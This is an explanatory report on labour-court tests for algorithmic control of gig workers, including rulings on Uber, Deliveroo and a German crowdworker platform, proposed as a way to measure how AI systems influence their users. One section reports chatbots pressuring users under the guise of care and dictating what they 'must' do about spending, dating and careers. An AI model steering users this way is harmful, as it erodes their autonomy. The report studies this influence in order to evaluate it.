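# Legal tests for algorithmic control as a way to measure AI influence over people

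## What is algorithmic control, and why use it to measure AI influence?

Algorithmic control is control that a company exercises over people through software instead of through human supervisors. The standard case is a driver and a ride-hailing app. When a ride request appears, the driver has a few seconds to accept it. The app sets the fare, records whether the driver accepted, and collects a rating from the passenger. Courts in several countries have had to decide whether the company behind such an app controls its drivers closely enough to be their employer, and so which functions of the software amount to control. Researchers who study chatbots and other AI systems want to know how much these systems influence the people who use them, but they have no agreed way of measuring it. The indicators of control that courts have identified might give them one.

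### One driver and one app

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015), in *Working with Machines*, described the arrangement when Uber and Lyft were still new. They interviewed 21 drivers in 13 American cities, as well as 12 passengers, and read 128 posts from drivers' forums and 132 blog posts and other materials from the two companies. The apps have changed since, but the details show the mechanism clearly. According to Uber, each request went to the closest driver, who had 15 seconds to accept. Drivers could not choose their passengers and could refuse one only by letting the time run out. One driver complained that the map was zoomed in so far that anyone unfamiliar with the area could hardly tell whether the pickup was worth taking. The companies calculated an acceptance rate for each driver (rides accepted divided by requests sent) and occasionally guaranteed an hourly wage to drivers who kept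 it above a threshold. A driver whose acceptance rate and average rating fell too low risked a review or immediate deactivation, in which the company suspends or closes the driver's account.

These drivers also had the freedom, which few employees have, to decide where, when and how often to work. Nineteen of the 21 drove part time, and 11 worked for both companies. Uber and Lyft classified them all as "independent contractors", the American term for self-employed people who sell their services.

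It matters whether that label is right, because labour law commonly divides working people into employees and the self-employed. Hajn's *The International Labour Organisation's Recommendation No. 198 and Self-Employed Workers* (2024) also finds this division in the main international text on the subject. Employees work under someone else's authority and receive the protections of labour law in return, while self-employed people run a business, however small, and bear its risks. In the United States, contractors often go without unemployment insurance, employer benefits and collective bargaining rights (Wu, *The New Architecture of Control*, 2026). About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026). Many of them have no sick pay or injury insurance, and they can lose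 their income overnight if an app deactivates their account.

Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) makes the complaint behind most of the lawsuits, which is that companies call workers self-employed while their automated systems control pay, task allocation, ratings and account access. If the complaint is justified, the workers bear the costs of running a business without being free to run one. The two sides disagree about whether the workers are self-employed, so a court cannot settle the matter by relying on what they call each other.

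### Employees, subordination and the primacy of facts

Legal systems use different terms for the difference between the two classes. *Acting with AI* (2026) explains it in terms of American agency law, the law on when one person answers for another's acts. A client who specifies only the result and lets the worker choose the means has hired an independent contractor. A client who also controls *how* the worker does the job is an employer, and is therefore liable for harm that the worker wrongfully causes on the job. Lawyers in continental Europe speak of subordination, the position of a worker whose employer gives instructions, supervises how the worker carries them out and penalizes failures. Both versions depend on what EU legislation calls direction and control, the power to tell someone how to work and to make them comply.

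Nobody can observe a power directly, so courts look for indicators, which are observable facts that support a finding of control but do not prove it alone. The best-known international list is in the *Employment Relationship Recommendation, 2006 (No. 198)* of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards. ILO recommendations guide governments but do not bind them. Paragraph 13 suggests more than a dozen indicators. Some concern the work, such as whether the worker follows another party's instructions, belongs to that party's organisation, must do the job in person, keeps set hours, stays available, or uses tools that party provides. Others concern money, such as regular pay, dependence on a single source of income, and the absence of financial risk.

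The indicators on the list conflict for a ride-hailing driver in 2014. The driver owned the car, chose the hours and usually had other income, which suggests a business. The first indicator, work done on the instructions and under the control of another party, suggests employment, but it is also the hardest to judge with an app because no person gives orders. Much of the litigation over platforms (companies that organise paid work through an app or website) is about whether software can provide those instructions and that control.

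Paragraph 9 of the ILO Recommendation contains a second rule, which lawyers call the primacy of facts. The facts about how people work and are paid should guide the decision, even where a contract describes the relationship differently. A driver may have agreed to a clause that says "you are an independent business" and still be an employee. The rule matters especially for platforms because one side often sets the contract terms alone, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024). This law, usually called the Platform Work Directive, presumes an employment relationship where facts indicate direction and control, and it counts the use of automated systems among the relevant facts. The deadline for writing it into national law was 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*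 (2026).

The rule, first applied to factories and offices, has also worked well for app-based work. De Stefano, Durri and colleagues, in *Platform work and the employment relationship* (2021), reviewed the case law and legislation on platform workers in light of the Recommendation, which they called a "valuable compass". In June 2026 the ILO's member states went further and adopted a treaty, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), by 406 votes to 8. Article 9 obliges states to classify platform workers correctly, "guided mainly by the facts". Jeffrey Vogt of the Solidarity Center, a workers' rights organisation, argued that month on the OnLabor blog that this is the 2006 principle in slightly different words, and noted that the French and Spanish texts say "primarily". The treaty binds only the states that ratify it and takes effect a year after the second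 ratification, so it cannot be in force before June 2027.

### Algorithmic management

Lee and colleagues also coined the term "algorithmic management", which they defined as software algorithms that take over managerial functions and the institutional arrangements that support the algorithms. In the apps they studied, automated matching of drivers to passengers replaced a dispatcher, the map of high-priced areas replaced a manager's briefing, and ratings and acceptance rates replaced an appraisal.

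Algorithmic control has long since spread beyond ride-hailing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six of them. In the United States, 90% said that their firms used at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These figures are high partly because the definition is broad enough to count a firm that only uses a program to record working time. Tools that sanction poor work were less common (14% across all six countries) than tools that reward good work (23%).

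Little of this requires artificial intelligence. Wu gives the example of a fixed rule that shows a worker fewer jobs once their acceptance rate drops below a set percentage. A machine-learning model might produce much the same effect by predicting who will accept and adjusting how many jobs each worker sees. Wu argues that the technical difference does not matter for labour control. This is a useful precedent for testing AI systems, because it means the legal analysis never depended on how intelligent the software was.

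Three kinds of fact recur in the disputes: supervision, sanctions and restricted choice. Supervision is whatever the company can see of the work, such as a driver's location, acceptance rate and ratings. Sanctions are any penalties the company imposes for not complying, from a short log-off to the loss of the account. Restricted choice covers the options that the software removes, hides or makes impractical. A driver cannot pick the passenger, for example, or assess a destination in 15 seconds. All three support the company's power to instruct. An instruction is closer to advice if nobody can see whether a driver followed it and nothing happens to a driver who ignored it.

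A company can control workers without open sanctions or explicit instructions. The European Union's legislators wrote that a platform may exert direction and control directly or through "punitive measures or other forms of adverse treatment or pressure". *FareShare* (2025), which presents a tool that helps labour organisers claim lost wages when American drivers appeal against deactivation, uses the phrase "soft control" for techniques that direct work while the company avoids an employer's responsibilities. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, a nine-month study of Uber drivers, found that the company had significant *indirect* control over how they did their jobs, and attributed much of it to information that the company had and the drivers lacked.

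### Influence, steering power and control

Outside the workplace, people use "influence" and "control" almost interchangeably when they talk about AI. A test has to keep them apart.

AI influence is any change an AI system causes in what a person believes, chooses or does. If someone who meant to cook pasta asks a chatbot for ideas and makes lentil soup instead, the chatbot has influenced what they cooked. To be sure, we would have to know the counterfactual, which is what the person would have cooked without the chatbot or if it had given a different answer.

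Steering power is how far a system could change what its users choose or do, whether or not it does so. Suppose a navigation app shows a commuter the road they would have taken anyway. The app has not influenced the journey. But if the commuter would follow whatever route it showed, a change in the software could send them across town tomorrow. The app already has this steering power, although a record of past journeys would not reveal it.

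For a labour court, control requires a way to secure compliance. For example, a restaurant's scheduling program might assign a cook to work on Sunday, record whether the cook turns up, and give fewer shifts the next week to anyone who didn't. The restaurant controls the cook through the program, even on a Sunday when the cook wanted to work and would have come in anyway.

Control therefore usually brings steering power, but a system can have a great deal of steering power without control. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposal for governing human-like AI, describes a "stealth influence" in which a system pressures a user under the guise of care or expertise. Users do not defend themselves against it because it does not feel coercive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, describes a pattern of this sort. In exchanges of about 10 to more than 200 messages,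 users asked an assistant whether their spending, dating or career choices were "okay", were told what they "should" and "must" do, and often adopted the verdict as their own standard. The assistant spoke like a supervisor, but nothing in the description amounts to a sanction, so a test that looked only for penalties would miss the case.

Making the final decision does not necessarily put such users in control. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that choosing whether to use something an AI has produced is not enough to give a person control over the action it carries out. The same output can also be advice in one workplace and an order in another. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. The radiologists and physicians treated the software's output as a suggestion and made the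 final call themselves. In the management group, formal oversight, workplace norms or colleagues' expectations had made some recommendations the expected course of action.

### The proposal

An AI evaluation is a repeatable test of a stated property of an AI system. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how much AI assistants support human agency. It uses language models to write and check simulated user queries, then has a model grade the assistants' answers on six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation and deferring important decisions to the user. The assistants tested showed low to moderate support, with large differences between developers.

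The proposal is to use the courts' indicators of control to evaluate a different property, AI influence over people. Courts already infer control from what software does, and a tester could make the same kinds of observation about an assistant that answers questions, a companion that offers friendship or romance, or an agent that carries out tasks. For example, the tester could check whether the companion tracks how often the user writes and responds coldly after an absence, which alternatives the agent has already dropped when it asks for approval, and whether the assistant makes it harder to proceed once the user has rejected its advice. Nobody has yet worked out how to turn such observations into a score for these indicators.

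Legal tests for algorithmic control are attractive mostly because courts have had to learn not to accept a company's description of its own product, and to be wary of consent. Calling an AI system "just a tool" would carry no more weight than calling a worker an "independent contractor". The European Union's Directive assumes that platform workers often cannot refuse the processing of their data without harm to themselves, so it does not treat their agreement as freely given. *Situating Vulnerability* reaches a similar view about chatbots for a different reason. A user who has gradually handed over their judgement may be perfectly satisfied, so satisfaction is poor evidence of autonomy.

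These indicators, however, come from disputes about paid work. A driver who ignores the app may lose an income, while most people who ignore a chatbot lose nothing. Facts that reliably identify an employer may therefore poorly predict how strongly a chatbot steers its users. Only experiments can show whether the indicators have construct validity, meaning that they measure the property they are meant to measure.

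No published evaluation of AI systems appears to take its indicators from employment law, though several come close. *Acting with AI* applies the legal control test to a user's control over an AI agent, rather than the agent's control over the user. On that analysis, a user who tells an agent to "arrange a speaking slot" and leaves the rest to the software resembles the client of an independent contractor. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) scores conversations for coercion, but only conversations between AI systems. It counts a threat only where one party states or implies that refusal will bring a bad outcome, which is close to a lawyer's idea of a sanction. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) tests AI agents that act as managers. It grades them on matters such as reaching goals and respecting constraints, but does not measure how much they control the people they manage. Researchers have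 scales of algorithmic control for gig workers. According to *When Algorithms Manage Humans* (2025), most of these measure the intensity of control, meaning the strength of constraints and monitoring, and reveal less about whether workers can understand the rules or contest a decision.

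## How have courts found control in an app?

Courts have mostly found control in apps by using a test designed for human managers to ask which software features replace a manager's supervision. The two most detailed judgments concern Uber, in France in 2020 and in the United Kingdom in 2021. Both rely on details that a researcher could also record, such as how many seconds a driver has to answer a request and what happens after the third refusal.

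### The French Uber ruling

The French driver leased a car from one of Uber's partners, registered as self-employed and started work in October 2016. Uber permanently deactivated his account in April 2017, and he asked a Paris labour tribunal to reclassify his contract as employment. The tribunal considered the contract commercial and declined to hear the case, according to the *Rapport du Conseiller* (2020) from the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and labour disputes. The Paris Court of Appeal ruled for the driver in January 2019. Uber appealed to the Cour de cassation and lost on 4 March 2020.

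In *Ruling n° 374* (2020), the Cour de cassation applied the definition of subordination it had used since 1996. The test is whether the company has the power to give orders, supervise the work and sanction breaches. Work within an organised service can also indicate subordination if the employer alone sets the conditions. The driver had to rebut a presumption in French law that people who register as self-employed in this way are not employees.

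The findings about the app came from the Paris Court of Appeal, and the Cour de cassation decided that they were enough. The higher court leaves the facts to the lower judges and checks whether they drew the right legal conclusions from them, as its *Note explicative relative à l’arrêt n°1737 du 28 novembre 2018* (2018) explains.

The power to give orders was the hardest to find, because nobody at Uber told the driver which street to take. The judges found it in the way Uber set fares. Uber's algorithm set the price in advance for a particular route, and the contract allowed Uber to adjust the price if the driver chose an "inefficient route". The driver gave evidence of several such adjustments to his own fares. In the court's view, a driver who loses money by leaving the route has been instructed to follow it.

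As evidence of supervision, the judges cited how Uber treated drivers who turned down work. Uber did not deny that the app sent the message "Are you still there" after three refusals. In its charter, Uber invited drivers who did not want rides to disconnect, and the contract allowed it to restrict or deactivate access at its "reasonable discretion". Read together, these terms encouraged drivers to stay connected and at Uber's disposal in the hope of a ride.

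The judges concluded that drivers could not really choose the rides that suited them, as an independent driver would, although Uber said they could refuse any ride. A bailiff had recorded in March 2017 that a driver had only eight seconds to accept, and the contract showed that the driver sometimes learned the destination only at the pickup. This finding does not fit neatly under any of the three powers.

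The sanctions were easier to identify. Uber acknowledged that it temporarily disconnected drivers after three refusals. Drivers could also lose access if they cancelled more often than the rate Uber set for their city, or if passengers reported "problematic behaviour", whether or not the reports were true or the penalty proportionate. The judges also counted the fare adjustments as sanctions, though they had already used them as evidence of instructions and supervision. A researcher who scored the three powers separately and added them up would therefore count one mechanism three times.

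Uber's main defence was that drivers were free to connect at any time and place without notice, ignore requests, use rival apps and build up a private clientele. Uber argued that since the contract never obliged them to drive, it could not be a contract of employment. The court answered that choosing one's days and hours does not in itself exclude subordination, because a driver who connects joins a service that Uber organises.

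Uber also argued that it tracked drivers only to find the nearest car, protect passengers and calculate the price. The Paris judges had treated tracking as supervision regardless of Uber's reasons. The Cour de cassation upheld their decision on the evidence as a whole without discussing tracking separately, so its ruling is weak authority for treating tracking alone as control.

On sanctions, Uber compared deactivation to any business's right to drop a partner who breaks the contract. It also argued that there was no evidence that it had used the deactivation clause to make drivers connect to the app or accept rides. The court relied on the clause anyway. Its test concerns the powers a company has, even if it doesn't use them, and a driver who knows that Uber may close the account has a reason to comply before Uber does anything. An AI system can likewise have the power to steer people without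 using it.

Uber also argued that hiding the destination from drivers changed nothing, because French consumer law already forbade them to refuse passengers without a legitimate reason. The court dismissed this argument as "inoperative", meaning that it could not affect the outcome.

### Uber v Aslam

British law has a third class, "workers", between employees and the independently self-employed. Workers are entitled to the minimum wage and paid leave even without a contract of employment. Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, two London drivers, brought a test case for worker status, and an employment tribunal ruled in their favour in 2016. In *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021), all six UK Supreme Court justices who decided the final appeal agreed with the tribunal. The judgment therefore does not establish that Uber's British drivers are employees in the French sense.

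Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, treated the degree of control as a touchstone of subordination and dependence, so more control makes a stronger case for worker status. He did not use a fixed list of powers. He also refused to start from the written contract, which Uber's lawyers had drafted and drivers could not negotiate. The contract included a clause stating that Uber did not "direct or control" drivers. Lord Leggatt held that such clauses were void, because otherwise a company could use its contracts to avoid paying the minimum wage.

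Five of the tribunal's findings were especially important to him:

- Uber set the fares. Drivers could charge less but never more, and any discount came out of their own pockets.
- Uber dictated the contract terms, including the terms on which drivers carried passengers.
- Uber constrained the choice of rides once a driver had logged on.
- Uber controlled much of how drivers delivered the service, through approved car models, directions in the app and ratings.
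- Uber kept contact between driver and passenger to a minimum, so that drivers could not win customers of their own.

Uber limited drivers' choice of rides by withholding information and penalizing refusals. A London driver had ten seconds to respond to a request and saw the passenger's rating but not the destination. If the driver's acceptance rate fell below 80%, Uber sent increasingly severe warnings. A driver who then declined three trips in a row could not use the app for ten minutes. Lord Leggatt compared this to docking an employee's pay, and Uber called it a "penalty" in an internal document.

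Uber said it logged drivers off to remove those who had left the app running while away from their cars. Lord Leggatt replied that this could explain the log-off, but not why Uber shut drivers out for the next ten minutes. His method would also suit testing AI systems. An evaluator would take a feature's stated purpose, work out what that purpose requires, and ask why the feature does anything more.

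Lord Leggatt distinguished Uber's ratings from those on hotel-booking sites. Hotel-booking sites publish ratings to help customers choose, and hotels want good scores for ordinary commercial reasons. Uber's passengers could not choose a driver. Uber instead monitored the ratings and put drivers with at least 200 trips and an average below 4.4 through a series of "quality interventions". If the average did not recover, it deactivated their accounts. He called this "a classic form of subordination". A checklist that recorded only whether a platform has ratings would classify the hotel site and Uber the same way.

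Like the Paris judges, the British court was not swayed by good motives. Lord Leggatt accepted that refusals delay and annoy passengers, but he asked whether the system put drivers in a position of subordination and found that it "plainly" did. He gave no less weight to the controls that Uber attributed to licensing rules, since a driver is under the same control whether the company wants it or the regulator requires it.

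### Control while the driver is logged on

Lord Leggatt addressed drivers' freedom to choose their hours by comparing them to waiters and fruit pickers. Many waiters and fruit pickers work for the same employer on and off, and neither side owes the other anything between engagements. They can still be workers, or even employees, during each engagement. But he added that in some cases, occasional work may suggest that a person is also independent while doing it.

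The UK Supreme Court still had to decide when a driver's work begins. Uber said that drivers worked only while carrying passengers, or at the earliest once they had accepted a trip. The tribunal had counted as work all the time a driver spent with the app on, inside the licensed area, and ready and willing to accept trips. The court upheld this, partly because Uber's welcome pack for new drivers described logging on as "going on duty" and defined this as being willing to accept requests. Drivers could turn down any particular trip, but Uber penalised those who turned down too many, so they were obliged to accept at least some.

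Lord Leggatt found it harder to decide whether a driver who also has a rival's app open is waiting at Uber's disposal, and called this a matter of fact and degree. Drivers were at Uber's disposal if its market share left them no practical alternative, but might not be if they could genuinely offer themselves to competitors at the same time. The tribunal had no evidence of another such app in London in 2016, so the drivers won the point. The answer might have been different for the same software in a city with several competing apps.

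By this reasoning, people's freedom to close a chatbot or other assistant whenever they like is a weak defence against the claim that it strongly steers them while it is open.

### Delivery riders

The French court had rejected the free-hours argument once before, in its first case about a delivery platform. The meal-delivery company Take Eat Easy gave its cyclists "strikes". They got one strike for refusing a delivery or failing to repair a puncture, two for missing a booked shift, and three for insulting a customer. Riders with two strikes in a month lost a bonus, those with three were summoned to discuss their motivation, and those with four had their accounts deactivated. The Paris Court of Appeal had thought this looked like an employer's power to punish, but had held that the riders' complete freedom to choose their shifts ruled out employment.

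The Cour de cassation (2018) overturned that decision. The lower court had found no orders, since the app only suggested routes and the rider's handbook contained what the court considered common-sense advice. But the app tracked the rider's position in real time and counted the kilometres, and the company could impose sanctions. The higher court held that those two facts were enough to establish a power to direct and control the work, even without orders. This makes Take Eat Easy a stronger precedent on tracking than the Uber ruling.

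Spain's Supreme Court added an argument about ownership in its judgment of 25 September 2020 on Glovo, a Spanish delivery platform. It held that Glovo's digital platform was the essential means of production and that the motorbike and phone the rider supplied were minor by comparison, although supplying them might suggest a small business. The court also considered how a score affected riders' access to time slots, which is a form of control through rewards.

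In the Netherlands, the Supreme Court's Deliveroo judgment of 24 March 2023 required courts to weigh all the circumstances. These include the nature of the work, integration into the organisation, authority, economic dependency and genuine entrepreneurial risk, according to Mondaq's *The Uber puzzle*. WageIndicator's *Legal rights and the labour market in the Dutch context* reports that Dutch courts found Deliveroo's riders to be employees. Control does not automatically take priority over the other factors, and signs that the worker runs a real business can outweigh it.

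Deliveroo won in Britain eight months later. A union wanted the company to bargain with it on behalf of riders in Camden and Kentish Town, and the UK Supreme Court decided the dispute in *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee and another* (2023). The court asked whether the riders had an employment relationship under article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects trade unions. It answered using the indicators in the ILO's 2006 Recommendation.

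The riders had an almost unlimited right to send someone else to do the job. The court found this totally inconsistent with an employment relationship, because employees undertake to do the work themselves. A contract clause granting such a right can be a sham, so Deliveroo's conduct mattered. The Central Arbitration Committee, which first decided the case, had found that the company did not police the use of substitutes or punish riders for it. Deliveroo did not terminate riders' contracts for accepting too few orders or being available too rarely, and it did not object if they worked for competitors at the same time.

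The ruling did not overturn *Aslam*. The union had permission to argue only the human rights point, so the court never reconsidered whether the riders were "workers" under domestic law. The right to send a substitute is also an awkward indicator of influence. It shows that Deliveroo did not insist on a particular rider, but the app might steer the substitute just as strongly.

### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

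On 9 July 2025 the French court again applied the three-part test to Uber, and this time found no subordination. *Uber (enfin) sous le seuil de la subordination* (Ranc, 2025) attributes much of the change in the app to a 2019 French transport law, which forbids platforms from ending a contract because a worker refused rides and requires them to show the distance and minimum price in advance. Drivers could now choose their own route, and before accepting a ride they saw the minimum price and the time and distance of both the pickup and the ride. Three refusals still led to disconnection, but a driver could reconnect almost immediately with one click, according to CMS's *Uber n’est pas un employeur*, a commentary by the law professor Grégoire Loiseau.

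This is the closest thing to an experiment in the case law, with the same court, company and test but a different version of the app. The comparison is still loose, because the drivers were different too, and the judges also relied on the drivers' freedom to work elsewhere and build up their own clientele. Loiseau argues that the law was meant to hide the most telling signs of control. Ranc expects other platforms to adapt in the same way. Any published test of AI systems would give developers a similar incentive to change the features being tested, whether or not the changes made the systems steer people less.

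New Zealand's highest court reached the opposite result on 17 November 2025. In *Rasier Operations BV and others v E Tū Incorporated and another* (2025), all five Supreme Court judges held that four Uber drivers were employees. Three of them accepted the lower courts' finding that Uber controlled every aspect of the service very closely while drivers were on the app, from the choice of route to the policing of drivers' behaviour. The other two agreed on the outcome but thought it wrong to examine only the time when drivers were logged on. They also considered the drivers' freedom to choose their hours and work for others, but found that it was outweighed by Uber's control, the drivers' integration into its business and their lack of any realistic chance to build businesses of their own. New Zealand has since changed its legislation through the Employment Relations Amendment Act 2026, which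 is now in force, according to an update in Jackson Russell (2025).

An Amsterdam court classified Uber drivers as employees in 2021, partly because of algorithmic management and the disciplining effect of ratings, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam court rules in favour of employee status Uber*. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that ruling on 27 January 2026 and held that six drivers who had joined Uber's appeal were self-employed, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The court relied on the drivers' investment in their cars, their financial risk, and their freedom to set hours and refuse rides, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026). The court added that other Uber drivers might still be employees. Two people can therefore do the same work through the same app and have different legal statuses, so a Dutch classification cannot serve as a score for the app itself.

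Whether the courts were consistent depends on how much these differences reflect the facts of each case. The evidence was similar, though. Judges read contracts and internal documents, looked at how the app behaved, and examined what had happened to particular drivers. None of the rulings relied on an experiment that measured what drivers would have done under different conditions, such as how many more rides a driver would have refused without the ten-minute log-off. The table shows what the courts used instead.

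| App feature | Legal indicator | Type of evidence | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare adjustment after an "inefficient route" | Instruction, supervision and sanction | Contract clause; adjustments to the driver's own fares | Cour de cassation, Uber, 2020 |
| Message after three refusals | Supervision | Driver's statement, which Uber did not deny | Cour de cassation, Uber, 2020 |
| Eight seconds to accept; destination sometimes hidden | Restricted choice | Bailiff's report; contract clause | Cour de cassation, Uber, 2020 |
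| Loss of access after cancellations or complaints | Sanction | Uber's charter for drivers and passengers | Cour de cassation, Uber, 2020 |
| Fares set by the app | Control over pay | Contract terms; findings on how fares worked in practice | UK Supreme Court, Uber, 2021 |
| Ten-minute log-off | Sanction | Findings on the warning system; internal document with the word "penalty" | UK Supreme Court, Uber, 2021 |
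| Minimum average rating of 4.4 | Supervision and sanction | Findings on how Uber used the ratings | UK Supreme Court, Uber, 2021 |
| No exchange of contact details with passengers | No chance to build a business | Instructions to drivers; design of the app | UK Supreme Court, Uber, 2021 |
| Real-time tracking and "strikes" | Supervision and sanction | Contract terms; rider's handbook; the rider's own statistics | Cour de cassation, Take Eat Easy, 2018 |
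| Free use of substitutes | No duty to do the work in person (against employment) | Contract clause, checked against the company's conduct | UK Supreme Court, Deliveroo, 2023 |
| One-click reconnection; price and distance shown first | Weaker sanction and wider choice (against employment) | Lower courts' findings on the updated app | Cour de cassation, Uber, 2025 |

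## Can rewards and rankings count as control?

AI assistants seldom give their users orders or punish them for disobeying, so the legal tests would be of little use in studying these systems if control always required orders and penalties. In December 2020, two courts ruled on apps that worked largely through incentives. Germany's highest labour court found that a system of points and levels helped make a worker an employee. A court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's ranking of its riders was discriminatory, but it did not decide whether they were employees.

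### The German crowdworker

The German case, which the Bundesarbeitsgericht decided in *Arbeitnehmerstatus eines Crowdworkers* (2020), concerned a man who checked how shops and petrol stations displayed branded products. The platform, which SALDRU's *The Platform Economy* identifies as Roamler, split its clients' orders into small jobs and offered them through an app to a "crowd" of registered users. He worked about 20 hours a week, earned an average of €1,749 a month and completed 2,978 jobs in 11 months. In April 2018 the company emailed him to say it would offer him no more work and would delete his account.

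On paper, he did not have to accept any job, and the company did not have to offer him one. Offers usually stayed open for two to four weeks, and the pay rose the longer nobody took them. The company said that he had cancelled 17 accepted jobs without penalty, and that it punished late or faulty work only by not paying for it.

Each job also earned him experience points, which raised his level in the app and let him hold more jobs at once. By the end he had reached level 15 and could hold 15 jobs. Users kept their level even if they accepted no jobs for a long time. Because the levels rewarded activity without penalizing inactivity, this case is a cleaner test of incentives than the Uber cases, where drivers were logged off.

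Two Munich courts rejected his claim. In their view, an app that appealed to people's play instinct did not put them under significant pressure (Gramano and Stolzenberg, 2021, *Platform work and the notion of 'employee' under the German legal System*).

The Federal Labour Court agreed with the Munich courts that the framework contract was not an employment contract, because it did not oblige anyone to work. But under section 611a of the German Civil Code, what people actually do overrides the label in their contract. The section defines employees as people who work in "personal dependence", bound by instructions and subject to outside determination (*fremdbestimmt*). The court relied on outside determination to hold that a platform's incentive system can create personal dependence by organising work so that people do what the company wants without being told.

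It looked first at what happened after the worker accepted a job. The app listed every step, and he usually had two hours to finish. He could decide whether to take the photographs before or after asking the questions, but little else. He also had to do the work himself. The framework contract allowed subcontractors, but the app's terms of use treated sharing an account as "misuse or fraud".

His freedom to refuse jobs made it harder to classify him as an employee, but the court considered what users had to do to earn a reasonable hourly income. The app offered work up to 50 kilometres away, and a single job paid too little to be worth the trip. Users had to combine several jobs on one route, and their level determined how many they could combine. To earn that much, they therefore had to accept jobs regularly, keep checking the app and stay available. The managing director had called the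 levels the "gamification" part of the app, and the court concluded that the company used them deliberately to keep people working. The court treated the 2,978 jobs as one continuous employment relationship.

The worker gained less from the ruling than the principle suggests. The email had not validly ended his employment, because German law requires notice on paper, but a formal notice ended it in July 2019. The court sent his claim for three months' pay back to the lower court in Munich to work out the amount.

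### How far the German ruling goes

Under the judgment, rewards count as control only if the company has taken organisational measures that lead people to accept work continuously and to complete it in person, within a set time and to precise specifications. The court did not consider it enough that the same people happen to keep accepting jobs, or that they depend on the income. A platform that gave points to freelance designers who worked as they pleased would probably fail this test.

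German lawyers disagreed about how much the ruling had changed. Kiel, who presided over the case, called the app's design an essential element in finding that the worker was an employee. The industry association Bitkom (2020) described the ruling as a decision on an individual case. Thüsing (2021), in *Der „gelenkte“ Arbeitnehmer* ("The 'Steered' Employee"), argued that the court had redefined who counts as an employee. Gramano and Stolzenberg report that most of the commentary was critical. The critics thought the worker depended on the company economically but not personally, and many would have preferred an intermediate status without protection against dismissal.

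Gramano and Stolzenberg also consider it an open question whether this kind of steering would be enough if a worker received no instructions at all. Most AI assistants give their users no instructions, so the ruling supports counting incentives as one indicator of control among several but does not show that they suffice alone.

The court's reasoning about cancellations is less convincing than the rest of its decision. It reasoned that users who cancelled an accepted job broke the terms of use, so the cancel button gave them no right to withdraw. But if the worker had pressed it 17 times without consequences, the duty to complete accepted jobs existed mainly in the written terms, and courts in these cases normally give more weight to what happens in practice.

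Nobody measured whether the levels changed what the worker did. The Munich appeal court had found that he chose his jobs freely, uninfluenced by incentives or threats. The Federal Labour Court replied that this overlooked how little freedom he had after accepting a job. It then inferred the effect of the levels from what an economically minded user would do. The company's records could have provided better evidence, such as whether he accepted more jobs when he was close to the next level.

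### Deliveroo's ranking in Bologna

In Italy, Deliveroo used a ranking to decide which riders could choose their shifts first. Every Monday, riders could book shifts for the following week. According to the order of the Tribunale di Bologna (2020), the 15% of riders with the best statistics could book from 11:00, the next 25% from 15:00 and the rest from 17:00, when fewer shifts were left.

The statistics combined two scores. A rider's reliability score fell if they booked a session but did not log in within its first 15 minutes. Their participation score depended on how often they made themselves available at the busiest times, 20:00 to 22:00 from Friday to Sunday. The unions that sued Deliveroo said riders also lost points for cancelling less than 24 hours ahead, which the company denied.

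Deliveroo argued that booking was optional, since riders could log in without it, refuse any order and stay away from work whenever they liked. On this view the ranking was a privilege for reliable riders. But the number of sessions was limited, so when high-ranked riders booked early, fewer sessions were left for the others. Because the groups were defined as percentages of riders, a rider could also drop out of the first group just because other riders had improved. The German worker's level could not drop for that reason.

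Three unions brought this discrimination case, and the judge considered it unnecessary to decide whether the riders were employees, because a 2019 Italian law gives self-employed delivery riders the same protection against discrimination as employees. Bollettino ADAPT's *Algoritmi e lavoro tramite piattaforma digitale* points out that a court in Palermo had dealt with employment status five weeks earlier. Cases about algorithmic management are much rarer than cases about status. Hiessl's *Case Law on Algorithmic Management at the Workplace*, first published in 2021, covered 22 judgments and nine administrative decisions in Europe by April 2025.

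The unions claimed indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule applies equally to everyone but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Italian law protects personal beliefs, and the judge held that these include trade union commitment. A rider who booked a session and then joined a strike lost reliability points, just as a rider who was ill or overslept did. The judge found the system discriminatory because it treated these absences alike, so riders who exercised a right lost priority for future work.

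The unions had to present facts that suggested discrimination, and Deliveroo then had to disprove it. The unions did not have to name a rider who had suffered or prove that Deliveroo meant to punish strikers. Purificato's *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm* therefore describes the order as finding the booking system "potentially" discriminatory. On 2 November 2020, before the ruling, Deliveroo stopped ranking riders for bookings, but the judge ruled anyway because the unions also wanted a declaration and damages. Deliveroo had to pay €50,000, according to IOE's *Italy*.

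The Deliveroo ruling depended on whom the pressure harmed, not on how strong it was. If Deliveroo had excused absences for strikes and illness, the ranking could lawfully have pushed riders just as hard on all other days. An evaluation could reuse the ruling's description of how the ranking worked, but should not treat the outcome as a measure of how strongly the ranking steered riders.

Courts deciding employment status have sometimes given booking systems little weight. *Platform workers*, by the KU Leuven labour lawyer Hiessl (2022), drew on more than 320 European judgments and administrative decisions. Only two expressly addressed Deliveroo's switch from booked shifts to free log-in, and both found it irrelevant. A Belgian decision held that Deliveroo was not an employer before or after the change, and a Dutch one held that it was an employer throughout.

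### Monitoring without consequences

To reward riders for logging in on time, a company must record when they log in. Courts disagree about whether such monitoring counts as control by itself. According to Hiessl, some courts treat tracking and ratings as relevant in themselves, while others require proof that the platform or its algorithm attaches consequences to signs of poor performance.

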